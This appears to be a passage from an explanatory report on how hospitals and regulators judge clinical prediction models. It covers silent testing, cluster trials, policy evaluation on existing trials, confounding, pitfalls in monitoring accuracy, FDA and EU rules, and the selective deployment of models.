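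Hospitals can also run a model silently on current patients, without showing anyone its predictions. In *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) call for such a period to be mandatory. A silent test can uncover poor accuracy or too many alerts before they affect anyone, but it can't show whether the model improves outcomes.

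### Randomised trials

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign wards, practices or groups of clinicians to work with or without the model. Randomising individual patients is simpler, but a doctor who learns something from the model's advice about one patient may then treat patients in the control group differently too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the cluster trial the ultimate test of a new treatment policy. The trial's results include the effects of doctors ignoring or misunderstanding the model.

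Such trials can be very large. Suppose 5.0% of patients die when doctors use an old model and 5.5% when they use a more accurate new one. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 31,000 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cluster trial needs more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The number grows by a factor of

**1 + (m − 1) · c,**

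where m is the number of patients in each cluster and c measures how similar their outcomes are. With 500 patients per ward and a c of 0.01, the factor is about 6, so each arm would need about 187,000 patients.

Schuler and colleagues suggest comparing two models directly by randomising which one triggers the alerts during each hospital stay. The trial could be much smaller if it included only patients for whom just one of the models would trigger an alert. Suppose these are 5% of patients, and 20% of them die with the old model and 30% with the new one. They then account for the whole half-point difference in deaths across all patients. Detecting the difference within this group would take about 580 patients, which the hospital could find among 11,600 admissions. The hospital would have to run both models on everyone, and the trial would not measure indirect effects, such as alerts taking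 staff away from other patients.

A trial's average result can still hide harm to a small group, and it depends on which outcomes the researchers count. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid unpleasant treatment. They suggest asking patients how they weigh length of life against unpleasant treatment and including their answers in the analysis.

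### Scoring a policy on an existing treatment trial

Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's effect without giving it to any doctor. They take a completed trial that randomly assigned patients to treatment or no treatment, and work out what the model would have recommended for each patient. Then they average the outcomes of the patients whose assignment matched the recommendation.

Take the model that splits patients into a good-outlook half and a poor-outlook half, and leads doctors to treat only the good-outlook half. Suppose an earlier trial of the treatment had 2,000 patients, with 500 treated and 500 untreated in each half.

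| | Treated, survivors of 500 | Untreated, survivors of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outlook | 80 | 75 |
| Poor outlook | 40 | 10 |

For each policy, the researchers use the two groups whose treatment matches it.

| Policy | Matching patients who survived | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 + 40 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Treat only good-outlook patients | 80 + 10 of 1,000 | 9% |
| Treat only poor-outlook patients | 75 + 40 of 1,000 | 11.5% |
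| Treat no one | 75 + 10 of 1,000 | 8.5% |

Treating patients according to the model would lower survival by 3 percentage points compared with treating everyone (95% margin of error about 1.3 points). The hospital could have discovered this harm before using the model, even though the model had a higher AUC than its predecessor.

The calculation is this simple because half the patients in the trial received the treatment. If two-thirds had received it, the researchers would have to give each untreated patient twice the weight of a treated one. They also need trial data that include the model's inputs, and they should use a trial whose data were not used to build the model.

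Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that the method assumes doctors will follow the policy. If doctors withheld treatment from only half the patients with a poor outlook, survival would fall to 10.5% instead of 9%. The patients in the trial may also differ from those the hospital sees, since many trials exclude people who are old or have several illnesses.

Small groups are a problem here too. If poor-outlook patients made up 5% of the trial, each arm would have only 50 of them. The margin of error for the treatment's effect on them would be about 8.5 points, larger than the 6-point effect.

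### Prediction under intervention from ordinary records

Most trials are too small to show how a treatment's effect varies with many patient characteristics. Records of ordinary care cover far more people, but doctors chose those patients' treatments for reasons that may also affect the outcome. To predict a patient's risk under each treatment from such records, researchers normally have to measure every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. Statisticians call this condition unconfoundedness.

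Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Their example is the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to have surgery, and age also affects survival, so age is a confounder and the analysis has to adjust for it. A genetic variant measured only for research may affect survival, but it can't have influenced the doctors' choice, so it isn't a confounder.

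The table uses invented numbers to show what the adjustment does.

| | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 younger patients | 640 of 800 survive (80%) | 140 of 200 survive (70%) |
| 1,000 older patients | 100 of 200 survive (50%) | 400 of 800 survive (50%) |
| All patients | 740 of 1,000 survive (74%) | 540 of 1,000 survive (54%) |

If we ignore age, surgery seems to raise survival by 20 percentage points. Comparing patients of similar age shows a gain of 10 points for younger patients and none for older ones. But if surgeons also avoided operating on frail patients and the records don't mention frailty, these figures would be wrong too.

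Some methods can estimate a treatment's effect even when a confounder wasn't measured. One uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects which treatment a patient gets but has no other connection to the outcome. Living near a surgical centre might qualify, unless people who live near one are also richer or healthier. These methods all rely on assumptions that may not hold exactly, so van Amsterdam and colleagues advise checking how much the results would change if the assumptions were wrong.

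A treatment trial can test a finished model's predictions of risk without treatment against outcomes in the untreated arm, and its predictions of risk with treatment against outcomes in the treated arm. A cluster trial of the model can't test these predictions directly, because doctors still choose each patient's treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think an ordinary prediction model may be good enough if researchers can cheaply test it in a cluster trial before hospitals adopt it. They expect many accurate models to fail that test, however. When a trial would be too expensive, impractical or unethical, they prefer prediction under intervention because its effect on patients is easier to foresee.

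### Simulating the care pathway

A simulation follows imaginary patients through a hospital or clinic, with and without the model. Researchers have to specify how many patients arrive, how often staff follow the model's advice, how long each step takes, and how many beds and clinicians are available. They can then see whether, for example, a lower alert threshold would overwhelm the staff.

*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified at least 886 studies over three decades that developed or evaluated a decision-support system. Fewer than 3% simulated the care pathway, and most of those appeared after 2019. The true number of simulation studies is probably higher now, because the search dates from May 2023 and the review excluded proprietary systems that don't disclose their algorithms.

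Some of the simulations only compared outcomes with and without a finished model. Others also varied the assumptions to see whether the result held, or used the simulation to improve the model. Dorosan and colleagues noticed that the studies neglected staff well-being, which matters if an alert system adds to their work.

Simulation is inexpensive, and researchers can repeat it for every new version of a model. But it can't show a treatment effect that nobody built into it. The simulation of the readmission clinic, for example, assumes that visits work equally well for everyone, so it can't show that they help low-risk patients more than high-risk ones.

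### How monitoring accuracy can mislead

Hospitals often check a model's accuracy after they start using it, and retrain it if accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall because the model is helping patients, and the AUC of a harmful model can rise.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a warning sign that means a 30% risk of kidney failure without treatment and 8% with it. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. A new model takes the sign into account and predicts 30%, so doctors treat all these patients and kidney failures fall from 300 to 80. A year later, the model seems to overestimate their risk, because the records show that only 8% had kidney failure. The hospital retrains it on those records, and it now predicts 8%. On the same records, the Brier score for these patients improves from 0.122 to 0.074. But 8% is below the threshold, so doctors stop treating such patients and kidney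 failures return to 300 per 1,000.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues studied this problem in a 2023 simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes their three scenarios. In the first, retraining a model on data from patients it had already affected could worsen its performance. In the second, a hospital used one model and later built another. If using a sepsis model prevents sepsis, it also prevents some of the resulting deaths, so a later model that predicts death learns from altered records. In the third, a hospital used two models at once, and acting on one model's predictions made the other's out of date.

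The damage this does in a real hospital depends on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works. If doctors ignore a model, it can't distort the records. Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Developers could then leave those patients out of later training data or account for the treatment they received.

### What to monitor instead

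A model's effect on patients' welfare depends on whose treatment changes and how much the treatment helps them, so hospitals should monitor who gets treated, in each group and at each level of predicted risk. The hospital in the survival example would then see within weeks that treatment of the half of patients with a poor outlook had dropped from 100% to zero. If it tracked only deaths, it might need months to notice the harm, and the model's AUC would be rising the whole time.

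To judge whether such a change is harmful, the hospital needs evidence about how well the treatment works in that group. It should also track the group's outcomes, including side effects.

Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the model gives weak evidence, because care also changes in other ways. Hospitals can get a better comparison by introducing the model ward by ward in random order. While it is still unclear whether the model helps, they could also hide its predictions for a small random share of patients. Those patients' outcomes would show what happens without the model, and their records would be safer to use for retraining.

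### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
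- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a single blood-pressure reading.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Under this guidance, many risk scores need no FDA review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if a professional considers the result and the software meets the other conditions. Software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to question the result. Similarly, the agency oversees software that predicts death in hospital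 from near real-time measurements, but under the same conditions does not intend to enforce its rules for software that estimates a patient's chance of dying in the year after a lung transplant.

For software it does not oversee, the FDA recommends describing the data behind the model, its validation results, and any groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely. It does not ask for evidence that patients benefit. As the American statin debate shows, a heart-risk score can change treatment for millions of people, and it could do so without any FDA review.

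The FDA's commissioner said the revised guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger, both lawyers, found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

The most detailed advice on AI software that does count as a device is in draft guidance that the FDA issued in January 2025. Makers of prognostic software may need to report calibration, discrimination and survival analysis. They should also plan to analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics and clinical site. These groups need not be large enough for firm conclusions unless the maker claims a specific level of performance in one of them. A submission can therefore include a group of, for example, 40 patients, even if the results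 for that group are too imprecise to rule out serious harm.

The draft allows evidence from studies of patients' outcomes but does not require it for every device. For some, laboratory tests or studies of accuracy may be enough. For some products, the agency wants to know how well clinicians perform with the software, not only how well the software performs alone. This is closer to a measure of benefit, but better decisions in a test don't show that patients do better. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that finalising this guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

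The draft also encourages makers to watch for changes in performance after sale, though the agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices it clears because they resemble existing devices. The draft notes that users may be slow to notice a prognostic model's errors, because the staff who see a prediction may not see what happens to the patient. Hospitals would have to link predictions to patient outcomes to know whether acting on the predictions helped.

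Makers can also update approved AI software without a new application for each change if they submit a plan that describes the future changes and how they will test them, under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that some modifications still need a new submission. A plan that tested only average accuracy could allow an update that shifted errors onto a small group of patients.

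In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about the devices' benefits and risks before sale and rely even more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would be a bad change if the monitoring measured accuracy but not patient outcomes.

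Hospitals also build models for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models developed and used in academic medical centres. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### What the European Union asks for

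The European Medicines Agency regulates medicines and does not approve most medical software. Its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers AI used to develop drugs or guide their use. The agency considers a model high-risk when a drug's approved instructions rely on it to select patients or set doses. It expects developers to test the model's performance and guard against bias. The evidence that patients benefit comes mainly from trials of the drug.

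Prediction software sold as a medical device in the EU falls under the Medical Device Regulation. Makers must show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but those benefits can include outcomes related to diagnosis. A diagnostic model can therefore meet this requirement without a trial showing that patients live longer or feel better.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Makers must manage risks, check their data for bias, state how accurate the system is, allow human oversight and monitor the system after sale. Where appropriate, they must also report its performance for particular groups of people. The Act does not require a trial that measures patient outcomes.

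These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### Checklists and research guidelines

The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) endorses a prediction model only if it satisfies a published checklist. The checklist covers, among other things, which patients the model is for, when to make the prediction, and whether the model is accurate in other datasets. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, one item lets developers either ignore treatment or include it as an input without considering how doctors chose it. Both options can produce misleading predictions, and the checklist doesn't require testing what happens when doctors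 use the model.

Researchers also have guidelines for designing and reporting studies. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) names several current ones, including TRIPOD+AI for reporting prediction models and STANDING Together for describing datasets. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 update of an older tool, helps reviewers judge whether a study's estimates of accuracy are biased.

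| Rule or guideline | Accuracy | Results by subgroup | Evidence of patient benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on exempt decision support | Recommends describing it | Recommends naming untested groups | No |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Yes | Yes, but small groups are acceptable | For some devices |
| EMA reflection paper | Yes | Expects checks for bias | Mainly from trials of the drug |
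| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Depends on the device | Yes, but diagnostic outcomes can count |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Where appropriate | No |
| AJCC checklist | Yes | No | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Checks whether estimates are biased | Considers fairness | No |
| DECIDE-AI | Yes | Encourages it | Early signs only |

Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers advising researchers and found that recent ones preferred net benefit to measures that ignore the consequences of errors. The papers commonly recommend, as a rule of thumb, validating a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Few studies have that many in every small group of patients.

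Van Geloven and colleagues want guidelines to go further and require developers to state which treatment conditions their predictions assume, and to use prediction under intervention for any model meant to guide treatment.

### How much evidence to demand

The main argument against requiring trials is that they delay patients' access to good models. Trials are expensive, and a developer may replace a model before its trial ends. Even a simple update such as recalibration, which Binuya and colleagues describe as one of the most widely recommended ways to update a model, can move thousands of patients across a treatment threshold. Requiring a new trial for every such change would discourage hospitals from correcting models they know are wrong.

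A harmful model can spread to hundreds of hospitals while looking accurate in all of them. Without a comparison group, any extra deaths it causes may go unnoticed.

Suppose a new model will affect a million patients a year and, compared with the old one, either prevents or causes 5 deaths per 1,000 patients. Experts think there is a 70% chance that it helps. If hospitals adopt it immediately, it prevents an expected 2,000 deaths a year (0.7 × 5,000 − 0.3 × 5,000). They could instead spend a year on a trial with 62,000 patients, half of whom get the new model, and adopt it only if the trial shows that it helps. Assuming the trial's result is correct, the model prevents about 62 expected deaths in the first year and 3,500 in each later year.

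The trial is the better choice if hospitals would otherwise use the model for more than about 2.3 years. If the experts are 90% sure that the model helps, that threshold rises to almost nine years. Critics of trials therefore have a stronger case when there is good evidence that the model's advice helps patients, or when developers will soon replace the model. But they can't rely on accuracy to show that the advice helps, and a trial's findings may still apply to the model's successors.

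Hospitals can also make trials cheaper. The clot-prediction trial in Nashville used the hospital's computer system to randomise more than 17,000 stays, and the Welsh practices received their tool in random order as it was introduced. If a hospital is going to switch models anyway, choosing at random which wards switch first costs little. Schuler and colleagues suggest randomising which model triggers the alerts, which would let a hospital compare each update with the version before it.

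It would also make sense to require more evidence for models whose mistakes would do more harm. The case for a trial is stronger when a model leads clinicians to withhold an effective treatment, or changes care for patients with a lot at stake, than when it adds a cheap and safe check.

### Withholding a model from some patients

*Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) sets out three options for hospitals when a model works well for most patients but is unproven or less accurate for a minority. They can wait until the model works equally well for everyone, use it for everyone despite the risk, or use it only for patients for whom it is safe and leave the others to clinicians.

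Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, argue for using a model only for patients who are well represented in its training data, with breast cancer and melanoma as examples. They argue that waiting would cause many avoidable deaths among these patients, while using the model for everyone could harm the rest. They accept that some underrepresented patients would temporarily go without it.

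Gallifant and colleagues doubt that developers know enough to make this choice. Good results for a group in early tests may not last in a real hospital, so the benefit used to justify excluding other groups may be smaller than it looks. They also distinguish differences in performance that have biological causes, such as a disease that looks different in women and men, from those that reflect unequal care. Goetz and colleagues share part of this concern, because groups that have had poor care in the past are often missing from the data, and excluding them again could widen the gap.

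Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) point out in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* that collecting better data could take years or even decades, so a "temporary" exclusion may last that long. They favour levelling up, which means improving care for the disadvantaged group instead of holding everyone else back. In cancer screening, this might mean using some of the time AI saves to more carefully check the patients it can't yet assess.

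Whether exclusion harms a group depends on what its members get instead. In the hospital with groups A and B, keeping the old model for B saved more lives than giving everyone the new one. But even a less accurate model might be better than a long wait for an overworked specialist.

A model that tests have shown to be worse for a group is also different from one that nobody has tested enough in that group. In the second case, Vickers and colleagues' argument about net benefit applies. If the best estimate is that the model would help the group, lack of statistical significance is a weak reason to withhold it, unless the possible harm is much larger than the likely gain. A hospital that excludes a group can run the model silently on its members to collect the missing evidence on accuracy without affecting their care.
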